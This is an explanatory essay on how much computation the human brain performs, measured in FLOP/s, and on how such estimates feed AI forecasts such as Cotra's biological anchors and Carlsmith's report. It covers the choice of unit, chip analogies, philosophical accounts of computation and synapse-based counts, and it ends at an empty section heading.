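# Which physical quantity counts as computation when brains are compared with AI

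## The brain, the FLOP, and forecasts based on brain compute

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The forecaster uses this estimate as a guide to how much a machine of comparable ability would need, then asks when AI developers will be able to afford it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made such forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the most detailed version. Ajeya Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world economy ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). These forecasts all need a figure for the brain, usually in operations per second, and the published figures vary enormously.

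AI Impacts' literature survey, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, gives a range from 1e12 (a 1 followed by twelve zeros) to 1e28 operations per second. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was published in 2008 and gives 1e43 for the most detailed simulation it has an estimate for. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by 31 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

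Most of that gap comes from what each author decided to count. The table gives some of Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures, along with earlier estimates they collected.

| Quantity counted | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 1e12 to 1e14 |
| Average activity of 1e8 groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Signals that the brain's energy supply can support | 2e15 |
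| Signals across connections between neurons, at 200 per second | 2e16 |
| Individual neurons and their connections | 1e18 |
| Voltages in 1e15 small segments of neurons | 1e22 |
| Concentrations of about 100 chemicals in 1e16 segments | 1e25 |
| Switching in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells | 1e28 |
| Position, velocity and state of 1e25 single molecules | 1e43 |

The last row gives the computation needed to follow every molecule separately, at a thousand operations per molecule per step and 1e15 steps per second. Sandberg and Bostrom did not suggest that thinking requires this. Participants in their workshop, according to AI Impacts, found the levels at 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 most plausible for an emulation. The highest of these is still ten million times the lowest.

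Estimates that count the same thing also differ, though by less. One estimate in the Future of Humanity Institute list multiplies 1e11 neurons by 100 to 10,000 connections each and by 100 to 1,000 signals per second, which gives a range of 1e15 to 1e18. Better measurements of the brain would narrow such a range. They would do much less to narrow the gap between a count of signals and a count of molecules, because people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which of the two matters.

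### One signal, from cell to cell

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a resting voltage of about 70 thousandths of a volt across its membrane, negative on the inside. Its branching fibres, called dendrites, receive signals from other cells, and each signal raises or lowers the voltage slightly. If enough voltage-raising signals arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold. Channels in the membrane then open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps by about a tenth of a volt and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike. The firing decision is the process by which the neuron's inputs determine whether and when it spikes.

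The spike travels down the axon, a long fibre that leaves the cell body and splits into many branches. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so they carry information mainly through their timing and frequency.

Each branch of the axon makes contact with other cells at synapses, junctions with a gap of about twenty millionths of a millimetre. When a spike reaches a synapse, calcium flows into the axon's tip and makes it release packets of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, although at many synapses a spike often releases none. The neurotransmitter drifts across the gap and attaches to receptors on the receiving dendrite, which open channels and shift that cell's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event. The size and direction of the voltage shift depend on the strength of the synapse, called its synaptic weight. Weights change with experience,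 and neuroscientists generally regard those changes as a large part of how brains learn. The receiving neuron combines this small shift with hundreds or thousands of others, and their combined effect determines whether it fires.

Some neurons also release neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin. These chemicals often spread beyond a single synapse and affect whole populations of cells, for instance by altering how easily they fire or how readily their synaptic weights change. The effects can last for seconds or much longer.

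Researchers have counted computation at nearly every stage of this route. One can count arrivals at synapses, firing decisions, or events in the channels, receptors and molecules that produce them. One can also ignore these parts and measure the energy the cell uses to restore its voltage, or the number of spikes passing between cells.

The basic quantities are less controversial. An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which many authors round up to 1e11, and runs on about 20 watts. Cotra uses a range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or very roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, with each synapse receiving about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Those rates come from a companion study for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), and are around a hundred times lower than the 100 or 200 signals per second in several older estimates.

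### The FLOP and what it leaves out

Cotra and Carlsmith both express brain compute in floating point operations. A floating point number is written as in scientific notation, with a set of significant digits multiplied by a base raised to some exponent. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two units are easy to confuse because much of the literature writes "FLOPS" for the rate.

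The FLOP suits AI because running an artificial neural network is mostly floating-point arithmetic. The network passes numbers along connections between simple units, and each connection has a weight, which is one of the network's adjustable parameters. In the simplest design, the computer multiplies the incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two FLOP per parameter each time the network runs. This resembles a spike arriving at a synapse, which is one reason many people in the field find it natural to count each synaptic event as one or a few FLOP, though that conversion may be wrong.

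Carlsmith illustrates the scale with two machines in use in 2020. Nvidia's V100, a processor widely used in AI at the time, delivered about 1e14 FLOP/s for around $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4e17 FLOP/s, and the programme that produced it cost about a billion dollars.

A figure in FLOP/s doesn't measure how much information a computer can hold in memory, which can be the tighter limit. Carlsmith reports that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step (the interval at which a simulation updates its variables).

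FLOP counts also leave out bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move numbers between its memory and its processors or between processors. Arithmetic units do nothing useful while they wait for data. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with computers by their communication instead.

FLOP/s figures also depend on precision, the number of binary digits the computer keeps for each value. A chip can usually do many more operations per second at low precision. The V100 reaches 1e14 FLOP/s only when it multiplies 16-bit numbers in dedicated circuits, and at 32 bits it reaches roughly a tenth of that. Fugaku's figure is for 64-bit numbers. So even comparing those two machines mixes units, and neither precision closely matches a synapse, whose strength may be worth only a few bits.

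Carlsmith handles the first two omissions by assumption. His estimates suppose that the machine has enough memory, bandwidth and other resources to use all of its FLOP/s, but not an absurd abundance of them. The upper limit matters because memory can substitute for arithmetic. A machine with unlimited storage could look up a prepared answer to every possible input and do almost no calculation. A brain estimate in FLOP/s therefore doesn't establish which actual computers could match a brain, since a machine with enough FLOP/s may lack the memory or bandwidth to use them.

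### Running a system and training one

Moravec and Kurzweil compared hardware with the brain directly. Moravec estimated the brain's operations per second by scaling up from the retina, and Kurzweil estimated them from connections between neurons. Both plotted the falling price of computation to estimate when a machine as powerful as a brain would become cheap. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra says that "cheap" usually means $1,000 or $10,000.

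The standard objection is that a computer also needs the right program. Both men considered this. Moravec argued that computer power determined the pace of AI research, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software. But their comparison of machine with brain did not estimate what it would take to find the program.

Modern AI makes it possible to attempt a forecast based on brain compute, because developers now find most of the program by computation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as a brute-force alternative to writing instructions by hand. The network starts in a random state, tries a task an enormous number of times, and adjusts its weights a little after each try. Every AI system therefore has two separate compute requirements. Run-time compute, measured in FLOP/s, is the compute needed to operate the finished system. Training compute,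 measured in FLOP, is the total used to produce it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times more.

The difference matters a great deal for the older forecasts. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is about 1e15 FLOP/s. In 2020, ten V100s could have supplied that for about $100,000, and Fugaku could have supplied several hundred times as much, but no one had a program that would make either do what a person does.

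Cotra's report tries to estimate how much compute it would take to find that program. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the report's reasoning into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much. Cotra defines a transformative model as a single trained system that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if it were copied and used everywhere.

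The reasoning begins with the brain's run-time compute, for which Cotra takes 1e15 FLOP/s as the central value. Cotra supposes that a transformative model would need about ten times more, and explains to Filan that two considerations partly offset each other. The model would not have to do everything a brain does, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes, which might raise it by two.

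Run-time compute then gives the size of the model. Networks of a given design perform a fairly constant number of FLOP per parameter, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s should have something like 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Size in turn gives the amount of training data, since larger networks need more examples. Cotra puts the pieces together like this:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

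F is the model's run-time compute per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs, with K and α fitted to theory and to existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A data point takes about a second or less for a model that predicts the next word, but may take ten minutes for one that learns from wins and losses at a strategy game.

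Suppose a developer wants a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. Cotra guesses that it would have to be bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. She sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the formula gives about 65 billion data points of an hour each. Multiplying the data points by the horizon and the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2e25 FLOP, which Cotra prices at $200 million in 2020. If feedback after one second were enough, the cost would fall by a factor of 3,600, which is why Cotra calls the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in this part of the method.

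A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used to estimate the training compute of a future AI system. Cotra uses six of them:

- Lifetime anchor: the computation that one human brain performs between birth and the age of about 32.
- Evolution anchor: the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.
- Genome anchor: the training compute of a model that runs at brain-like speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, and gets feedback over a year or more.
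- Short-horizon neural network anchor: the training compute of a roughly brain-sized network on tasks of one second to about 17 minutes.
- Medium-horizon neural network anchor: the same for tasks of about 17 minutes to 12 days.
- Long-horizon neural network anchor: the same for tasks of about 12 days to 32 years, long enough to cover a human generation.

The six anchors reflect different views about how much developers would have to repeat of the process that produced the human mind. The lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can write a learning procedure about as good as a baby's, while the evolution anchor assumes that they would have to search for one about as wastefully as natural selection did. Cotra gives most weight to the three anchors between these, which extrapolate from how AI developers train networks.

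Cotra converts training compute into a forecast year by projecting three trends: algorithms that need less computation for the same result, falling hardware prices, and growing budgets. Forecasters often account for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. The method assumes that computation is the main obstacle. Karnofsky finds the method informative but lists this assumption among the ways it could be too optimistic, because a developer also has to hire researchers and find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at a task like scientific research.

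Cotra tells Filan that the brain's FLOP/s is the most important number in the model because it enters every anchor. The lifetime anchor multiplies it by a billion seconds. In the neural network anchors, a model that uses more FLOP/s also has more parameters and therefore needs more data, so an error of one order of magnitude in the brain estimate becomes an error of nearly two in the training compute. The evolution anchor also depends on the choice of unit. Its typical ancestor is a creature like a nematode, a tiny worm, to which Cotra assigns 10,000 FLOP/s because the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses.

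## What it means to say that a brain computes at a given rate

Cotra's figure of 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode refers to a computer that could stand in for the worm. The worm itself does not add or multiply floating point numbers, and as far as anyone knows, human neurons don't either. The computer could be one that matches the worm's behavior by any method, one that simulates each of the worm's neurons, or one that runs a network developers could actually train to do the worm's job. These may need very different amounts of compute, so a figure for one can mislead a forecaster who needs a figure for another.

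### Enough, least, brain-like and findable

Carlsmith explains the problem with an analogy. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river, wonders whether they have enough bricks, and knows of only one other bridge to learn from. They can count its bricks if it is a brick bridge, or, if it is steel, try to work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel. If they conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, the minimum is no higher than that, but they can't tell how much lower it is, because they have studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. If a friend asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, they can't answer until the friend explains what he wants to know.

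"How many FLOP/s is the brain?" has the same defect. It could mean any of these:

- How many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do everything the brain can do?
- What is the smallest number that would be enough?
- How many would the computer need if it had to work in the way the brain does?
- How many would it need if it had to be a system that some realistic training process could find?

Imitating a brain doing arithmetic can take far more computation than doing the arithmetic directly. A computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers with one FLOP. A person who can do it at all uses a great many spikes. If a machine imitated the whole brain at 1e15 FLOP/s and took ten minutes over the multiplication, it would use 6e17 FLOP. But brains did not evolve to multiply large numbers, and Carlsmith thinks recognising objects such as predators and food is a fairer test of what they can do.

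Requiring a system to work "in the way the brain does" doesn't determine a number until we specify how similar the two must be. We could require the same spikes to the nearest millisecond, or only the same rough division of labour between regions. Carlsmith worries that any such cut-off will be arbitrary, and that a loose enough one just returns us to asking how much computation is enough to perform the tasks. Requiring that training could find the system adds a different uncertainty, about which training methods lead to which systems.

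Cotra's forecast depends on what models training could find, since developers have to train a model before anyone can run it. Her starting figure, though, comes from Carlsmith's work on how much computation would be enough to match the brain. Her tenfold allowance for a transformative model covers part of the gap between what would be enough and what training could find, but it is largely a guess about engineering, and better neuroscience would not improve it much.

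Carlsmith has a narrower aim, which is to find a number F such that, for any cognitive task the human brain can perform, a computer with F FLOP/s could perform it too. A task here is a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week as well as an average reviewer would. Only inputs and outputs count, so the definition leaves open whether the computer would be conscious. F also doesn't have to be enough for one machine to match the best performance of every human.

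Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. A mechanistic estimate counts parts or events in the brain and assigns each a number of FLOP. A functional estimate takes the compute a machine uses to do what part of the brain does and scales it up to the whole brain. The third method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on its computation, and the fourth uses the communication between its cells as a clue to its computing capacity. Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic estimates, which range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and only sketches the communication method.

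Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. This is less certain than the much-quoted 1e15 figure suggests, since there could still be a chance of nearly one half that 1e15 falls short, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of compute is enough than to show that it is necessary.

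The experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple neuron models that have had some success and ask for strong evidence before adding anything, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for strong evidence before leaving anything out. Little is known about what most brain circuits do, so neither side can easily meet the other's standard, and each expert's estimate depends in large part on their starting point.

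### Counting parts in a chip

A mechanistic estimate can be tried on a machine whose true capacity is known. Carlsmith does this with the V100, the AI processor that delivers about 1e14 FLOP/s. It has about 2e10 transistors, the tiny switches from which engineers build digital circuits, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. Suppose an investigator who knew nothing about its design allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick, much as one might allow one FLOP per synaptic event. The result would be

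2e10 transistors × 1e9 ticks per second × 1 FLOP = 2e19 FLOP/s

which is 200,000 times too high.

The error comes from treating each transistor as if it did arithmetic, which takes a whole circuit of them. Carlsmith cites counts of about 3,000 transistors for a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers and more than 20,000 for one that multiplies 32-bit numbers. The V100 has 200,000 transistors for each FLOP it performs per tick, so even the larger circuit accounts for only about a tenth of them. Most of the others store numbers, move them, control the sequence of operations, or sit idle. Modelling the physics inside each transistor would overestimate the chip's computation by much more.

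The V100 shows that the error can be enormous, but not how large it is for brains, so it would be a mistake to apply the same correction to them. Dividing 1e15 by 200,000 gives 5e9 FLOP/s, far less than an ordinary laptop can do, and there is no reason to think that a synapse contributes to thinking as a transistor contributes to multiplication. A synapse might be more like a whole multiplier, or it might do more than one. Carlsmith points out that an investigator who doesn't know how a system works can also count too little, by choosing parts so coarse that a model built from them wouldn't perform the system's tasks.

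The MOS 6502, a much simpler chip used in the Apple I, makes it possible to compare several levels. Enthusiasts photographed its silicon through a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors connect, and wrote a program that simulates each one. The original chip ran at about a million ticks per second. One version of the simulator ran at about a thousand, on a computer that ran at about a billion, so each simulated tick took about a million host ticks.

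The naive rule of one operation per transistor per tick gives 3.5e9 operations per second for the 6502. This figure is thousands of times too high as a measure of the chip's useful work, since each instruction takes at least two ticks and the chip therefore executes fewer than half a million per second. It is also a few hundred times too low as an estimate of the operations the host would have needed to simulate the transistors at full speed. Emulators that reproduce the chip's instructions and ignore its transistors run the same games at full speed on ordinary computers. The computation needed to replace a 6502 thus depends heavily on the level at which the programmer copies it.

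The programmers who wrote those emulators had the chip's manual, but neuroscientists have no manual for the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how well neuroscientists could understand the chip without one, by applying standard methods from brain research to the simulated 6502. They treated the chip as an organism and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

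One method was to damage the transistors one at a time and check whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Damage to 1,565 of them made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for just one game. These belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that happened to matter for one game's start-up and not for another's. If cells in a brain had given the same result, someone might have concluded that they were specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also treated each switch from off to on as a spike and looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the latest point on the screen. They found some that responded strongly, although they knew that none of these was directly involved in setting the brightness. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some patterns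 followed real signals, including the clock. None of these methods led them to the registers, adders and instruction cycle that an engineer would use to explain the chip.

Jonas and Kording tested whether neuroscience methods could explain how a processor works, and did not estimate compute. But to calculate the V100's capacity correctly, an investigator has to know to count the multipliers. Methods that can't find an adder among 3,510 transistors, even with perfect access to each one, seem unlikely to find the corresponding part of a brain. This argument has limits. The team simulated only ten seconds of each game, and they say they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. A processor also reuses the same few circuits for everything, whereas different regions of the brain specialise to some extent.

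The 6502 work is also encouraging. The enthusiasts could build a simulator that runs the games because they knew the wiring and how a single transistor behaves, and they did not need to know what any group of transistors was for. Similarly, someone who could map a brain and model its cells accurately might establish an amount of compute that is enough to do what the brain does, without understanding how the brain thinks. However, that estimate might be far too high, with no way to tell by how much.

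### Whether a theory of computation can choose the unit

Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a physical system a computer, but they have not settled which level to count. Kersten (2026), reviewing Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, asks why phones, laptops and brains should count as computers when rocks, pails of water and planetary systems apparently should not.

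The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes computing from being modelled by a computer. Meteorologists use a lot of compute to simulate a hurricane, but this doesn't mean the hurricane performs that many FLOP/s. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1e43 operations per second is the compute needed to simulate a brain by tracking every molecule in it. One could give a similarly huge figure for a bucket of water, so the size of the number is no evidence that a brain computes with its molecules.

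The best-known division into levels in neuroscience comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, and Jonas and Kording adopt it. At the computational level, a scientist describes the problem a system solves; at the algorithmic level, the procedure it uses; and at the implementation level, the physical parts that carry out the procedure. These levels fit the different senses of brain compute quite well. The minimum compute needed to solve the problem depends only on the problem, since any procedure will do. A brain-like machine would have to follow the brain's procedure, and an emulation copies the brain's physical parts.

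Marr's levels don't yield a number, however. A description of the problem doesn't determine how many steps are needed to solve it, because some procedures can take far more steps than others. For example, one can multiply 4,321 by 8,765 by adding 8,765 to itself thousands of times, or by long multiplication, which takes 16 products of single digits and some addition. Implementation also spans several levels in a brain. Synapses, the channels in a membrane and the molecules that make up a channel are all physical parts, and Marr's scheme gives no reason to stop at one of them.

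A more radical difficulty arises from an account of computation that Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the states of the computation so that the changes match. Such pairings are easy to find. Suppose a rock warms in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures in turn. If we label the first and third "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock has gone through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, just like a simple circuit that keeps flipping its own output. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that steps through a limited set of states, and Putnam himself argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. John Searle argued in 1992 that which computation an object performs depends on how an observer interprets the object.

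If that were right, rates of computation would mean nothing. Someone could divide the rock's morning into a billion temperatures as easily as into four, which would multiply its operations per second by 250 million without changing the rock. Putnam's result is weaker for systems with inputs and outputs, but it still allows such a system to implement every automaton that produces the right output from the given input. There are infinitely many of these, and some take a few steps while others take vastly more. A brain's behaviour over a single period therefore doesn't determine how many steps it took.

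Most replies restrict the pairing. Jack Copeland and David Chalmers require it to hold also in circumstances that didn't occur. The rock fails this test because in the evening the same temperature would be followed by a lower one. Chalmers and others also require each state to cause the next, and the rock fails this test because the sun heats it. Anderson and Piccinini add that a physical state must carry no more information about the rest of the computation than the abstract state does. The rock fails here too, because its temperature indicates which "0" in the sequence it has reached, and this can't be determined from the "0" alone.

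These restrictions work well for ruling out computation in rocks, and they would also rule out an arbitrary count of operations in a brain, but they don't provide a way to choose between the serious candidates. The V100 meets the demands about causes and alternative circumstances whether an engineer describes it as 2e10 switching transistors or as a set of multipliers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions, and gives as an example models of a brain that divide space into cells of different sizes and time into steps of different lengths. Many of the brain estimates differ from each other in these same choices.

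Piccinini's mechanistic account is more demanding. It defines a computer as a system of organised parts that has the function of manipulating certain states according to a rule. Rocks and hurricanes have no such function. The rule has to be general enough that very different materials could follow it, as gears, relays and silicon can all add. The account also gives a reason to exclude some of the brain's activity from a count of its computation. Cells spend energy on maintenance and making proteins, and insofar as that only keeps them alive, it isn't part of the computation, just as the fan that cools a V100 isn't. Similarly, if only a spike's timing matters, the individual charged atoms that produce the spike are part of the material rather than the rule.

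But whether timing is all that matters is a question for neuroscience, and it can't be settled with Piccinini's account. The account also provides no way to choose between levels that all have computing functions. In the 6502, transistors make up logic gates, gates make up one-bit adders, and those make up an adder for whole bytes. Each of these parts has the function of processing digital signals. Engineers quote a V100's FLOP/s because its buyers want arithmetic, but nobody's wants can settle which operations to count in a brain.

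There may be no single correct description of the brain, according to Rosa Cao, who teaches philosophy at Stanford and whom Carlsmith interviewed for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019). If so, the brain has no one true rate in FLOP/s, but we can still ask how much compute would be enough to match its performance. Any description detailed enough to reproduce that performance gives a sufficient amount, whether or not the description is privileged. Several descriptions may meet this standard while requiring very different amounts of compute, and the one that requires the least is the most informative. So the useful question about each unit is whether a model that keeps it and leaves out everything below it could still perform the brain's tasks, and experiments can provide evidence on this.

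### Whether the brain is close to the minimum

Estimates of how much computation is enough to match the brain's performance would be more useful if the brain used close to the minimum needed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when he advised on Carlsmith's report, expected this of at least some tasks. According to Carlsmith, he thought the brain performs these tasks with close to maximal efficiency and uses most of its resources to do so.

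Christiano's reason is that the replacement would have to perform a very broad range of tasks, each about as usefully as a person, across every input that a brain might meet. Programmers can often beat the brain on a narrow task by exploiting the task's peculiarities, as they do in arithmetic, but such shortcuts tend to fail when the inputs vary freely. A single task that nothing could do with much less computation than the brain would also keep the minimum for the whole range high, because a machine that can do everything the brain can do must be able to do that task.

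If Christiano is right, a sound estimate of the brain's compute is roughly the minimum as well as the maximum run-time compute that a machine would need to replace people at everything. Developers could not count on better algorithms to bring that requirement far below the brain's compute. This minimum would matter less for a machine with a narrower job, such as Cotra's transformative model, which doesn't have to do everything a brain does and might never have to do the task on which the brain is hard to beat.

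Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and some of his other evidence counts against it. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull, run it on little energy, specify it with a small genome and build it from slow, unreliable cells, and could never start over. An engineer without these constraints might find much more efficient methods. Eric Jonas, the co-author of the 6502 study, takes a similar view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019* (2019), where he calls biology a mess whose mechanisms are probably far from maximally efficient. But he doesn't conclude that the brain's parts are simple underneath, so his view doesn't support a low estimate.

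Evidence from people who lack large parts of the brain challenges the assumption that tasks require most of its resources. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people born without one reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments, although researchers dispute some of these reports and other people born without one are severely affected. In a study of patients who had one half of the brain removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures, 34 of 53 had IQ changes of less than 15 points after surgery. Carlsmith still expects that some tasks need most of the brain, and suggests that neurosurgery or calligraphy might depend on the cerebellum. It would also be odd if tissue that uses so much energy had persisted through evolution without being useful. Still, these cases make it plausible that many of the tasks AI developers care about need less than the whole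 brain.

Even if the brain were efficient, the choice of unit would remain open. The V100 is quite efficient at multiplying large matrices, in that no practical method uses far fewer arithmetic operations, but counting its transistors would still give 2e19 FLOP/s.

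## Counting synaptic events

Most published estimates of brain compute count synaptic events. Their authors multiply three numbers:

run-time compute = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per synaptic event

Carlsmith takes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 synaptic events per second across the whole brain. He then allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each event:

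low end: 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s

high end: 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s

The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude. The synapse count and the firing rate account for one each, and the amount of computation per synaptic event accounts for the other two. Measuring the first two factors perfectly would still leave the answer uncertain by a factor of 100, because the computation per event depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the brain's performance.

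### One method, many users

Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, suggested measuring the brain in synapse operations per second because the usual units of computer speed didn't seem to fit it. Carver Mead (1990), in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, also multiplied synapses by pulses per second. A rough count was enough for him because he wanted to compare the energy that brains and digital chips use per operation. Nick Bostrom (1998), Ray Kurzweil (1999) and Max Tegmark (2017) made similar estimates. The last column of the table gives the number of synaptic events calculated from each author's synapse count and Carlsmith's lower firing rates.

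| Author | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per second, as published | Events per second at 0.1 to 1 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Mead | 1e16 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 1e17 | 5e13 to 5e14 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

Bostrom's total is higher partly because he counted five bits for each signal. The figures in Mead's row don't multiply to the total given, and Carlsmith thinks one of them must be a mistake.

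The five estimates lie within a factor of 100 of each other, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than five, because all five authors assumed that a synaptic event equals about one operation, or a handful, and none of them tested this. If the assumption is wrong, all five estimates are wrong. Some of the agreement is also coincidence. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil, but Kurzweil assumed a firing rate 20 times higher, so their totals differ only by a factor of two.

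AI Impacts estimates the brain's communication at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 traversed edges per second, a unit for comparing supercomputers. The edges are synapses and a traversal is a spike crossing one, so the estimate is 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses multiplied by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Because this is the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's count of events, the overlap between the two ranges doesn't confirm his count.

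Merkle tried two other methods. One, based on the energy of nerve impulses, gave 2e15 operations per second, and the other, based on the retina, gave 1e12 to 1e14. Both results are below his synaptic figure. These methods are better checks than another synapse count would be, though each has its own problems.

### How many synapses, and how often they receive a spike

Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. They also begin to decay soon after death.

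The usual upper figure of 1e15 synapses looks hard to reach. About 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. The remaining neurons, roughly 36 billion, would need nearly 28,000 synapses each for the total to reach 1e15, but fewer than 3,000 each for 1e14. Still, Carlsmith doesn't rule out a total above 1e15, and he notes that widely cited numbers about the brain have often turned out to be wrong.

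The firing rate has changed more than any other part of the estimate. The older estimates of 100 or 200 firings a second are plausible as peak rates, since some human cortical neurons can fire more than 300 times a second for short periods. Kurzweil's figure of 200 is explicitly the maximum number of signals a connection could carry in a second, which he calculated in his 2005 book by dividing one second by a "reset time" of five milliseconds. The formula requires the actual rate, averaged over all synapses and over time.

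Recordings from living animals mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientists Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume an average of 1 to 10. An argument from energy suggests this average is too high.

In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the cortex's energy supply to estimate how often its neurons can fire on average. Every spike lets charged atoms leak across the cell's membrane, and the cell has to pump them back using ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. Lennie estimated that the human cortex uses 3.4e21 molecules of ATP per minute. Cells use much of this whether or not they fire. Keeping neurons at their resting voltage takes 28%, and doing the same for the brain's non-neuronal cells takes another 10%. Lennie divided the energy left for spikes by the energy that one spike uses, and then by the number of neurons, to get a sustainable average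 of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

The weak point in Lennie's estimate is the energy used by one spike, which he had to calculate from many uncertain quantities. When he chose values that all tended to underestimate this energy, the average firing rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second. He also calculated that at 1.8 spikes per second the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Merkle's and Mead's rate of 10 is therefore very hard to reconcile with the energy supply, and 100 is close to impossible. Carlsmith takes 1 as his upper value largely because Lennie regarded 0.94 as an overestimate. An average of 10 would require Lennie to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and would raise the high end of the compute estimate tenfold.

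If the energy argument is right, the higher firing rates that researchers have recorded need explaining. One possible explanation is that an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires. Suppose an electrode sits near 100 neurons, of which ten fire five times a second and the other 90 fire once every 20 seconds. An experimenter who analyses only the ten obvious cells will report an average of five spikes a second, when the true average is about 0.5. Shy Shoham and colleagues argued in 2005 that recordings miss large numbers of these nearly silent neurons. On one estimate, they make up more than 90% of the neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats. Shoham's group names the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum as an exception to this pattern.

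Energy use also links the firing rate to the synapse count. A spike that triggers 10,000 synapses uses more energy than one that triggers 1,000, so a brain with the most synapses probably can't sustain the highest average firing rate. Carlsmith raises this possibility but doesn't work it out. If it holds, 1e15 events per second, which combines both upper values, is probably less likely than either value alone.

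### What one arrival costs to model

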